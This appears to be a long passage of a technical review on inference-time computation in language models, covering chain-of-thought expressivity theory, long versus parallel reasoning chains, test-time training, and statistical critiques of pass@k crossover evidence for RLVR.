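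When a model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input and passes through all the layers again. A result that took every layer to compute is then available to the first layer for further computation. Li and colleagues use this in a proof that constructs, for any circuit, a transformer that writes one token for each gate. At each step, the transformer looks up the values of the gate's two inputs, which are already in the text, and computes the gate's output. A chain of $T$ tokens can therefore compute whatever a circuit with $T$ gates computes, however deep the circuit is.

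How much this adds depends on how the length of the chain grows with the length of the input, $n$. The known results make slightly different assumptions about the network, but they fit together roughly as follows:

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Also any task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the swaps |
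| A fixed power of *n* | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of *n* |
| Unlimited | Everything that any computer can compute |

Short chains (second row) add little because a chain of log *n* tokens has so few possible versions that a shallow circuit can examine all of them in parallel and pick out the one the model would have written. Longer chains have far too many versions for this.

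The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots as long as a worked solution before answering. The model did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the network more positions to compute on, but they carried no intermediate results back to the bottom layer.

### Unproven assumptions

Most of these limits rest on conjectures. The result about rearrangements assumes that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits can grow deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time (the fourth row of the table). Specialists generally think these two classes differ, but if they were equal, shallow circuits could in principle do everything that a chain of polynomial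 length can.

One version of the argument doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. If the precision of the network's numbers stays fixed as the input grows, a transformer that answers immediately falls into AC0, a class of circuits without majority gates. AC0 circuits provably can't determine whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With a chain of thought, a transformer can do this by keeping a running tally. Fixed precision is realistic, since models typically run on 16-bit or 32-bit numbers.

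Chen, Peng and Wu proved another unconditional limit in 2024, for problems that apply one function after another. But Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that the proof applies to a 28-layer model only once prompts reach about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, which is impossibly long. The theory identifies a real feature of the architecture, but only experiments can show whether it matters for problems of ordinary size.

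### Does the limit matter in practice?

Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to combine rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. To test whether the chain helped only by giving the network more to learn from, they also trained a version to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. That version also did poorly. The same training worked much better for adding numbers modulo 7, which a circuit can do in parallel. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from reusing intermediate results, at least in small networks.

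Kurtulush looked for the same pattern in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using standard benchmarks. In one condition the models had to answer almost immediately, usually within 32 tokens, and in the other they could write up to 2,048 tokens. Working step by step raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B went from 23% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The gains were 0 to 5 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice benchmarks that depend more on recalling facts.

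These results agree with the theory but don't confirm it. Problems in GSM8K take only two to eight steps, so a network with 28 layers or more could perhaps solve them without writing out any steps. The models have probably also seen far more worked solutions than bare answers, which would make answering directly unfamiliar. Kurtulush's assignment of benchmarks to complexity classes was also heuristic, and a language model that classified individual questions by type often disagreed with it. The experiment does show that a model with the same weights can score 23% or 91% depending on whether it can write out steps before answering.

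### One long chain against many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that on some problems, many short attempts can't do as well as one long one. This suggests that extra tokens do more than give a model more chances to find an answer. In the paper's task, a model gets a list of connections between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations. Exactly one destination can be reached from the starting point, so random guessing is right half the time.

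Their main theorem is that one chain can always find the answer if its length grows as a fixed power of the graph's size, while a majority vote over chains of fixed length does hardly better than guessing on some graphs, even if the number of chains grows that way too. The vote fails because each short chain amounts to a shallow circuit, and running many of them side by side with one majority gate on top still gives a shallow circuit. The theorem assumes that TC0 doesn't contain all of L. This kind of graph problem belongs to L, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only logarithmically.

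This theorem shows only that the number of short chains would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the graph's size, which is weaker than the exponential gap in the paper's full title, *A Long Chain-of-Thought Can Be Worth Exponentially Many Short Ones*. The exponential result comes from a simplified model in which a chain of thought looks up the neighbours of one point at a time, beginning at the start and moving only to points it has already found.

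In that model, Mirtaheri and colleagues study graphs with $d$ stretches in a row. Each stretch offers a short path of length $l$ and a long path of length $2l$, and the explorer can't tell which is which without following them. The shortest route has length $ld$. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\text{with } (1+\delta)\,2ld \text{ look-ups:} \quad P(\text{correct}) \ge 1 - e^{-\delta^2 d/2},$$

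$$\text{with at most } (1-\delta)\,\tfrac{3}{2}ld \text{ look-ups:} \quad P(\text{correct}) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + e^{-3\delta^2 d/4}.$$

With 400 stretches and $\delta = 0.2$, a chain with 2.4 times as many look-ups as the shortest route is right at least 99.9% of the time. A chain with half as many look-ups, which is still 1.2 times the shortest route, is right at most 50.001% of the time. A majority vote would need more than a billion of these shorter chains to be right two times out of three.

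The weak point is the simplified model, which Mirtaheri and colleagues justify by earlier work on how far transformers can follow connections in a single pass. They acknowledge that the model lacks direct theoretical backing. A real network might follow several connections in a single pass and so need shorter chains.

### Testing the separation

To see whether real networks behave this way, Mirtaheri and colleagues trained transformers with four layers on similar graphs, which also had dead ends. They gave each network the same amount of training text, written in one of three styles. On the largest graphs, the networks produced valid routes at very different rates:

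| What the network learned to write | Valid routes |
|---|---|
| The shortest route only | 0% |
| A route found by searching, without the wrong turns | 11% |
| The whole search, including the wrong turns | 100% |

The first network couldn't distinguish good turns from bad ones in advance. A random explorer would follow the shortest route about once in 768 tries on these graphs, and the network's success rates on graphs of different sizes matched this kind of guessing. At that rate, it would need roughly 530 attempts for an even chance of producing one valid route, whereas the network that wrote out its search needed one. Each additional stretch of the route would quadruple the first network's number.

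The table compares networks with different training, so it can't isolate the effect of run-time computation. Mirtaheri and colleagues came closer in another experiment, where they took the network trained on whole searches and limited the length of its chains without changing its weights. For the same total number of tokens, fewer, longer chains always did better than more, shorter ones.

Three language models with 32 billion weights showed a similar pattern on a smaller graph. They scored close to chance until they had about 1,000 tokens for a single chain, and voting helped only after that. The models used some of those tokens to describe an approach before starting the search, so a terser model might have needed fewer. Mirtaheri and colleagues also observe that once chains are long enough, running more of them can be a better use of computation than making them longer.

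They then applied a simple form of reinforcement learning to the network in the middle row of the table. It repeatedly attempted 500,000 problems and trained on its own valid solutions. On medium-sized graphs, its rate of valid routes rose from 21% to 92% after four rounds of this training, and its chains became longer. Before this training, the network had already sometimes recovered from a wrong turn by backtracking, although its original training text contained no examples of backtracking.

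This experiment partly supports both of the report's main positions. The training rewarded behaviour that the network already showed some of the time, as the sharpening view predicts. But that behaviour was useful because it gave the network more steps in which to search, and the problem was too hard for it with fewer.

### Carrying out a long plan

Graph problems require a model to decide where to look next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removes that difficulty by giving models the whole plan. A model receives a dictionary that assigns common words numbers between −99 and 99, then a list of words whose numbers it must look up and add. The task requires no outside knowledge or decisions, so the experiment measures only whether the model can carry out many simple steps without a mistake.

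When models had to answer directly, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. With reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 could add more than 100. Among other reasoning models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176, each with a success rate of at least 80%.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether parallel compute could replace chain-of-thought reasoning. They had Gemma 3 12B answer directly several times at each turn, using as many tokens in total as one answer with a chain of thought, and took a majority vote. Voting helped only slightly, far less than the chain of thought did. This is expected because a vote works only if the right answer is already the most common one. Direct answers also skip the intermediate sums, so no attempt produces partial results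 that another could build on.

The theory of shallow circuits doesn't explain this failure. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, as Sinha and colleagues point out, so a transformer could in principle learn to do it in a single pass. They therefore added a test that chains 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which they expect to be harder to do in parallel. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices, and with reasoning they did much better. But multiplying two small matrices takes only a handful of operations, so a limit that applies to very long inputs can't explain the failure. The models evidently never learned to do these calculations in a single pass, though they can do them by writing out the steps.

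### What a network can express and what it learns

There is a strong objection to the theoretical argument. Li and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but nothing guarantees that training will find them. Their construction stores the circuit in the network's position encodings, the numbers that mark where each token stands, and may use a different network for every input length, which is not how anyone trains models. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

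The objection applies only to the claim that long chains remove the limit on immediate answers. The limit itself holds for every possible setting of the weights, including whatever training produces. But the claim that long chains remove it is about what some weights could do. Only experiments can show whether a particular model does this, since a model with room for 100,000 tokens may still lose track of its reasoning after 500.

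Some of the ways models lose track are now fairly well understood. In a version of the addition task with one number per turn and no reasoning, Qwen3-32B got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the runs. Sinha and colleagues then planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in their input. The input also leaves out the models' earlier reasoning, which may help them start afresh.

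### The same weights write the long chain

Someone who thinks that run-time computation only reveals ability can accept everything so far. The same weights fail in a short answer and succeed in a long one, so perhaps the ability was in the weights all along and the extra tokens only let the model use it. On this view, saying that a larger token budget adds ability is like saying that a pianist gains an ability when someone provides a piano.

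Ability can consistently be defined as everything a network could do with any token budget, but this definition excludes almost as little as the one that counts any nonzero chance of success. With an unlimited chain of thought, some transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, including machines that run whatever program they receive as input. A single set of weights could therefore carry out any computation, given the right instructions and enough tokens, so under this definition it already has every computational ability.

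A useful statement about ability therefore has to mention both the weights and the budget, because on tasks like these neither can fully make up for the other. The budget determines how many steps the model can take. The weights determine how reliable each step is, whether the model notices its mistakes and how long it can continue before going wrong, which is why Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 differed by a factor of 18 on the same task.

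### When longer reasoning stalls

If run-time computation adds ability, one might expect more of it to keep helping. Often it doesn't. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two 32B reasoning models on 60 AIME problems at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. When a model tried to stop early they added the word "Wait", and when it reached the limit they forced it to answer. A 32B version of R1 scored as follows:

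| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

The gains clearly shrink, but the evidence of harm is weak. The final drop equals about half a problem out of 60, which shouldn't be possible if the model made one deterministic attempt per problem, as Zhou and colleagues describe. Their counts of how often the model abandoned a correct answer don't fit their description either. Each count is supposed to include every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should fall as the starting budget rises, but they rise from 31 to 83.

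Their individual examples are more convincing. In one, the model correctly counts 220 arrangements within 4,000 tokens, then concludes that it overcounted and changes its answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong and judged that in 54 of them the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. So longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, especially on easy problems, where accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens. Forcing the model to continue doesn't seem to be the main cause. In 312 samples where R1 wrote more than 8,000 tokens without being forced to, accuracy fell similarly with length, and right answers became wrong more often than wrong ones became right. Some of that fall may only reflect difficulty, since harder problems tend to draw longer reasoning. Still, a model that stopped at the right point would keep the gain of more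 than 25 points and avoid the loss.

A model that repeatedly revises its answers can also get stuck. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, studied methods in which a model summarises, criticises or combines its earlier answers and then writes new ones. They tested three such methods with three models on three benchmarks of mathematics and games. On average, 53.8% of the runs entered what they call an attractor within the first four rounds, meaning a small group of similar answers that the model is then unlikely to leave. Many attractors contained the right answer, but others trapped the model in a wrong one. With a single model, revising did not consistently solve more problems than the same number of independent attempts.

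This need not contradict the results on graphs, because the two experiments vary different things. In the graph experiments, the short attempts were too short to complete the search. Rance and colleagues gave their models room to reason within every attempt, so even the independent attempts were serial computations. They tested whether another round of revision helps more than a fresh start, and it often doesn't, because the model tends to reuse its earlier reasoning.

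Rance and colleagues partly fixed this by choosing a model at random for each response, from a pool of one stronger and two weaker models. The share of runs that entered an attractor early fell by 21 percentage points. Revision then found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than independent attempts drawn from the same mixture of models. Both methods used the same weights, so the extra solutions came from building on earlier answers. The gain is small, though, and the mixture also abandoned correct answers more often. It improved final accuracy only when the researchers adjusted how often each model was used during the run. They didn't test frontier models, which may behave differently.

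### Training on the problem at hand

In all these experiments the model's weights stay fixed while it works, but other systems use part of their run-time computation to change them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning. It generates a very large number of variants of the problem, tries to prove them, and trains on the results to improve its chances of solving the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, and some of its proofs took days of computation.

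Some of the variants are easy enough for the system to solve, so it has something to learn from even when nearly every attempt at the original problem fails. The same thing happened in the experiments where practice on short problems made longer ones solvable, except that here the practice problems all serve a single target.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) goes further by training the model on the target problem itself. It uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on problems with a graded score, such as how fast a program runs. A graded score shows which of many imperfect attempts is best, like the partial credit that allowed a model to learn the DELTA programming tasks. The method concentrates on the most promising attempts because it needs only one excellent solution to one problem, whereas the usual goal of training is good average performance across many problems. The paper reports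 new best results on problems in mathematics, programming and biology, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

It is hard to say whether these systems use ability they already have or gain new ability, because inference-time compute normally means computation after training has finished, and these systems keep training until they produce the answer. To a user who submits a problem and waits three days for a proof, the system looks like a model with a large inference budget, but its weights change during that time as they would in an RLVR run on an unusually narrow set of problems.

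Comparing the weights before and after training doesn't settle whether the ability is new. Suppose an evaluator saves the adapted network and gives it and the original the same number of attempts at the problem. If the adapted network succeeds more often, its weights have gained ability in the same sense debated for RLVR. But the whole system includes the program that generates variants and runs the training, and that program was there from the start. The system could always solve this problem with three days of computation, just as a reasoning model can solve some problems only after generating 10,000 tokens.

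If the operator deletes the adapted weights after a problem, the system starts the next one exactly as it started the last, and the training has no more lasting effect than a discarded chain of thought. Keeping the weights makes that computation part of the model's training history.

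## Whether pass@k comparisons show what they are taken to show

The sharpening view relies heavily on crossovers between pass@k curves. Treating a crossover as evidence of a difference in ability assumes that a correct final answer means the model solved the problem. It also assumes that the crossover isn't due to chance or the way the test was run.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, as on AIME, and they do so at smaller k when there are fewer plausible answers. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got every problem right at least once in 8,192 attempts. But random guessing among the 30 values would find the right answer within 100 attempts on about 97% of problems, so the perfect score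 is almost no evidence of skill.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that many of a base model's successes at large $k$ are flawed in this way. They show solutions in which Qwen2.5-32B reaches the right answer to an AIME problem through invalid steps. One problem concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model's solution treats the rhombus as a square and places the crossing point away from the origin, yet reaches the correct answer, 480. Another solution sets up a calculation about a tetrahedron, never carries it out, and gives the correct answer, 104. That number may have been a guess or may have appeared in the training data.

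Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. It uses the same estimator as ordinary pass@k, but the stricter count can produce a much lower score. If a model gives the right answer in 20 of 1,000 attempts but reasons correctly in only 2 of those 20, its ordinary pass@100 is 88% and its CoT-Pass@100 is 19%.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained version that the original crossover study had also tested. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff. The difference was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the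 base model needs only a few attempts to solve these problems with correct reasoning. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

The favourable results come from 60 problems and one pair of models. If they are right, they count against the strong form of the sharpening view, because the trained model would find valid solutions to more problems than its base model, given the same 1,024 attempts.

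### A model as the judge

There were too many of these solutions to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues graded them with an 8B language model that DeepSeek had distilled from a newer version of R1. It graded each chain of thought three times, and the researchers calculated separate scores for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. The trained model scored highly even when all three passes were required.

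Grading three times reduces the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. Its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, which could count against a base model that uses a sound method but writes a short solution. Leniency would favor the base model, because even a small rate of false passes adds up over many attempts. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of bad solutions has a 64% chance of passing at least one out of 20. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand on some of the most difficult problems, and they acknowledge that it is fallible. Yue and colleagues read solutions to a few hard AIME problems themselves and found valid base-model reasoning on most of them, so the judge may be stricter than a human reader.

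Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect better reasoning from RLVR, even though it rewards only answers. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, $\beta$ the same chance for incorrect reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage of the attempts with correct reasoning is

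$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. For example, if $p_c$ is 20%, $\alpha$ is 90% and $\beta$ is 10%, attempts with correct reasoning get an average advantage of about +1.46 and the others about −0.36.

The result is plausible, but it is consistent with the sharpening view, because it requires groups that contain both successes and failures and concerns correct reasoning that the model already produces some of the time. The effect is also incomplete in practice. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model soon got nearly every easy training problem right, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of those correct answers.

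### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues deal with lucky answers without judging the reasoning at all. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. Cover@0.2, for instance, counts only problems with a success rate of 20% or more. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all thresholds:

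$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau.$$

At $k = 1$ every threshold has the same weight. At $k = 256$, about 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1.2%. A comparison at pass@256 therefore measures almost entirely whether a model occasionally solves problems, and shows very little about how reliably it solves them.

Changing the success rate required to count a problem as solved can reverse a ranking. On a harder version of the probability problems, the starting model did much better than the RLVR models at large $k$, but its lead disappeared when Dragoi and colleagues required a success rate of 2.5%. Across five kinds of problem that differed from the training problems, the starting model solved 14.9% with a success rate of at least 20%, and 1.1% with a success rate of at least 80%. After GRPO, it solved 22.7% and 12.0%.

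But this doesn't settle whether the starting model was guessing. A 20% threshold excludes both lucky guesses and rare but valid proofs, and the sharpening view also predicts that training will make rare successes more reliable. Cover@τ shows what a pass@k curve leaves out, but someone still has to read the reasoning to find out whether the rare successes are genuine.

### Testing a whole curve at once

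Even with perfect grading, two curves can cross by chance. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, points out that researchers have mostly judged crossovers by eye or with a separate error bar at each value of $k$. Neither is enough, because the points on a pass@k curve all come from the same attempts at the same problems. If the base model has a few lucky successes on hard problems, its whole curve rises at large $k$. Finding the trained model behind at 100 neighbouring values of $k$ may therefore be little more evidence of a real crossover than finding it behind at one.

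Yang's method starts from the difference between the two models on each problem. For $m$ problems, the average difference is

$$\hat{D}(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\text{pass@}k_i^{\text{trained}} - \text{pass@}k_i^{\text{base}}\right).$$

Yang then uses a simulation to estimate how much this curve could vary with the choice of problems and attempts. The simulation draws one random number for each problem and scales that problem's deviation from the average by the same number at every value of $k$, which preserves the link between neighbouring points. Yang uses 4,000 repetitions to draw a band around the curve that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time.

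Yang accepts a crossover only if the entire band is above zero at some number of attempts, showing a clear lead for the trained model, and entirely below zero at a larger number, showing a clear deficit. A correction that ignored the link between neighbouring points would also guard against false alarms, but in one simulated comparison it detected a real loss only half as often as Yang's method.

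### Answers that run out of room

An evaluation has to limit the length of each attempt, and an attempt that reaches the limit without giving an answer counts as wrong. Yang found that this often affects the two models unequally. The clearest example is DeepScaleR-1.5B, which another group had trained by RLVR from a small model distilled from R1. Tested on the same 1,000 problems with three different limits, the two models gave these results:

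| Token limit | Starting model cut off | DeepScaleR cut off | Comparison at larger $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible crossing, not statistically supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported crossover |

Here the tight limit held back the starting model and hid a crossover, so removing the limit strengthened the case for sharpening. The change from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens is smaller than the labels suggest, because the trained model finished 1.1 points behind in one test and 1.5 points behind in the other, at different numbers of attempts.

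Token limits can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. On coding problems with 8,000 tokens per attempt, the results did not establish that DeepScaleR or ProRL did worse than the starting model. With only 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 50% of the starting model's attempts and between 61% and 82% of the trained models', and both trained models did worse than the starting model at every $k$ up to 64. A researcher who reported only one of these limits could have drawn either conclusion, depending on the limit.

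### Nine public models re-tested

Yang applied the paired test to nine publicly available RLVR models, four of them from the original crossover study, with token limits of roughly 3,000 to 16,000. Half of the 1,000 test problems came from MATH-500 and half from DeepScaleR's training data.

Six of the nine models visibly fell behind their starting models at some number of attempts, but only one, based on Qwen2.5-7B, met Yang's criterion for a crossover. The top of its band was below zero only from 114 attempts onwards, by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the result didn't hold after correcting for multiple tests. Two of the models that never fell behind had an easy comparison, because their shared starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, failed to finish 78% of its attempts.

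These results show that individual curves were weaker evidence than they looked, but not that the crossovers were false. For ProRL with a limit of 16,000 tokens, Yang estimates that a test on 1,000 problems would detect a real loss of the expected size only about 21% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take around 8,000 problems. The curves for all four models from the original study also crossed in the same direction, and Yue and colleagues had found that pattern on six mathematics benchmarks. This consistency is some evidence that the crossovers are real, even if no single curve is conclusive.

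Adding problems makes a loss much easier to detect than adding attempts does, because extra attempts can't reduce the variation between problems. With about a million attempts in total, a comparison using 128 attempts per model on each of 4,000 problems would detect the DeepScaleR loss 88% of the time at a strict significance level, while one using 512 attempts per model on each of 1,000 problems would detect it 49% of the time. Small competition sets are especially unsuitable, because a loss of two percentage points is less than one of the 30 problems in AIME24, compared with 21 problems in a set of 1,060.

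### A cleaner test on 1,060 problems

For a fairer comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training data, and raised the token limit to 32,768. Yang fixed the analysis plan in advance and had four trained models and their starting models each attempt every problem 128 times. All the starting models had already learned from R1's solutions, so the test concerns RLVR applied after distillation, not to a purely pretrained model.

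The table gives each trained model's lead over its starting model in percentage points. The last two columns count the problems that only one of the two models solved in 128 attempts. The gains are calculated from Yang's published losses and final differences.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Supported crossover | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
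| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No | 21 | 22 |

Both 1.5B models fell behind, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts by Yang's estimate. The evidence didn't support a loss for either 7B model, though both might still fall behind with more attempts. This is good evidence that crossovers occur in some RLVR models but aren't inevitable, at least within 128 attempts. The results only weakly support size as the cause, because the four models also differ in training data and methods. Skywork's small final deficit may also be overstated, since the limit cut off 7.6% of its attempts but only 2.8% of its starting model's.

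DeepScaleR solves 12 problems that its starting model missed in all 128 attempts, even though its overall pass@k falls below the starting model's at large k. Skywork's pass@k ends almost level with its starting model's, although 43 problems were solved by only one of the two models. The overall curve therefore can't show whether RLVR adds new solutions.

The counts don't prove the opposite view either, since some of the gains and losses are probably luck. The test supports only the finding that losses outnumber gains. To establish a new ability on a particular problem, researchers would need to sample many more attempts from the starting model and preferably read the trained model's solution.

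### Two problems with the same starting point

The most striking evidence in Yang's data comes from two AIME 2024 problems, each of which the starting model solved in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. If its success rate on the second had stayed at 14 in 128, the chance of it failing all 128 attempts would have been less than one in two million.

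Together these two problems reproduce a crossover. Their average single-attempt success rate rises from 11% to 41%, while the number solved at least once in 128 attempts falls from two to one. The average does not show that success rose sharply on one problem and disappeared on the other.

A simple version of the sharpening view predicts that RLVR raises success rates on problems where the base model's rate is above some threshold and lowers them on problems below it. Yang rejects this because problems with the same starting rate ended up with success rates that were too different. Fitting a single curve to the ProRL data makes problems with a starting rate below about 4% seem to get worse. But when the analysis allows similar problems to respond differently, success rates on hard problems rise on average, and the late loss comes from a small group of problems whose rates fall to zero.

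That average improvement comes from a fitted slope that excludes a group of problems whose success rate fell to zero. With that group included, the average for the very hardest problems drops slightly. The starting model had solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR solved 11 of these at least once, and ProRL solved 15. On the problems they still solved, their median success rate was seven times the starting model's. DeepScaleR failed every attempt on the other 16, and ProRL on the other 12, although an unchanged model with a true success rate of 1 in 128 would fail every attempt on about 10 of the 27.

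Yang also reports that the crossovers disappear after removing the problems that the trained model lost. At 128 attempts they must, because only gains and ties remain. A more informative test replaces each problem's outcome in the fitted model with the average outcome for problems of the same difficulty. This removes ProRL's crossover but only delays DeepScaleR's, from 23 attempts to 51. Unequal effects on similar problems therefore explain most, though perhaps not all, of the loss.

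### Stuck on one wrong answer

The lost problems make up about 3% of the test for the two 1.5B models and 1% to 2% for the 7B models. Formatting and token limits can't explain the 1.5B models' losses, since more than 99% of their attempts on these problems ended normally with a readable answer. On a typical lost problem, more than half of the attempts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models still solved. For about half of the lost problems, that answer was already the starting model's most common mistake.

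In one geometry problem, for example, the correct answer is 179/250, but the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In its working, it identified the overlapping regions that make 89/125 wrong, then expressed doubt about this and went back to its first calculation.

Yang tested whether a better start would help by giving ProRL the opening of a correct solution, written by its starting model, on each of nine lost problems. With up to 128 tokens of help, ProRL failed all 288 attempts at each length tested. It succeeded 2% of the time with 2,048 tokens and 17% with 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution. The starting model's solutions had been verified, so the trained model did lose some ability on at least these problems. Some other losses were less complete. ProRL eventually solved nine of 22 problems it had lost in an earlier test, while the other 13 remained unsolved after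 4,352 attempts each.

Sharpening can produce this split, because what happens to the right answer depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer 11% of the time on two problems, and training raises the probability of every answer to the fourth power, as in power sampling:

| Problem | Right answer before | Wrong answers before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
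| Scattered mistakes | 11% | 89 answers at 1% each | 99.4% |
| One tempting mistake | 11% | One at 60%, 29 at 1% each | 0.1% |

The example leaves out the reward, which favours correct answers during training. But no reward corrects the model on new test problems, where a general tendency to settle on its most likely answer could have this effect. Yang derives a similar dependence on the distribution of mistakes for an idealised form of RLVR. If this tendency is the main cause of the lost problems, they fit the idea of sharpening well, even though they contradict its simple threshold version.

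### Rare solutions that training never sees

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on what happens during training. The problems at risk are those the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts, which is rare but often enough to find a solution with many attempts. During GRPO training, the model often learns nothing from such a problem because every attempt in the group fails, while updates from easier problems keep changing the shared weights. The model may lose the rare solution before training can reinforce it.

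Zhou tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B. For each training problem, the base model makes eight attempts. If at least one succeeds, GRPO proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, the training only penalises the model for moving away from the base model's behaviour on that problem. Zhou reports that, across three training runs, this method reached a pass@256 of 73.0% on competition problems, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. Its pass@1 was also higher than ordinary GRPO's, at 29.0% compared with 25.1%.

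These results deserve caution. Zhou's scores for the base model and for ordinary GRPO, at both 1 and 256 attempts, match to the decimal those reported by Yue and colleagues, who trained for 150 steps. Zhou describes three new runs of 1,000 steps each, so the match for the trained model would be a remarkable coincidence. The paper also counts 654 lost problems in the at-risk group but only 201 among all problems, which is impossible if both counts come from the same test set. The explanation may still be right, but it needs support from independent experiments.

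The mechanism also can't directly explain the losses Zhou measured, because they were on problems outside the training set. The model never had a chance to reinforce its rare solutions to those problems, with or without the remedy, so the mechanism could only have acted through similar problems in the training set. Yang accepts that missing successes may contribute, but objects to Zhou's simplified model, in which a problem's starting success rate alone determines whether training helps or harms performance on it. The two AIME problems with identical starting rates are a clear counterexample.

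### Measuring up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the training method, so Yang also trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yang trained four with GRPO for 100 updates, with different group sizes or a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model, and trained the fifth to imitate 1,405 reference solutions. Yang tested them with 256 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems, then with 4,096 attempts at each of the 700 that were very hard for at least one model.

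All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, by between 10 and 17 problems out of 3,000. The version trained on reference solutions never fell behind and ended 24 problems ahead. This agrees with the earlier contrast between RLVR and distillation, but here both methods used the same base model and the same pool of problems. The lead from training on reference solutions is statistically clear at 4,096 attempts. The GRPO result is weaker, because only one of the four versions met the criterion for a crossover, and at 4,096 attempts the uncertainty bands for the gap included zero for all four.

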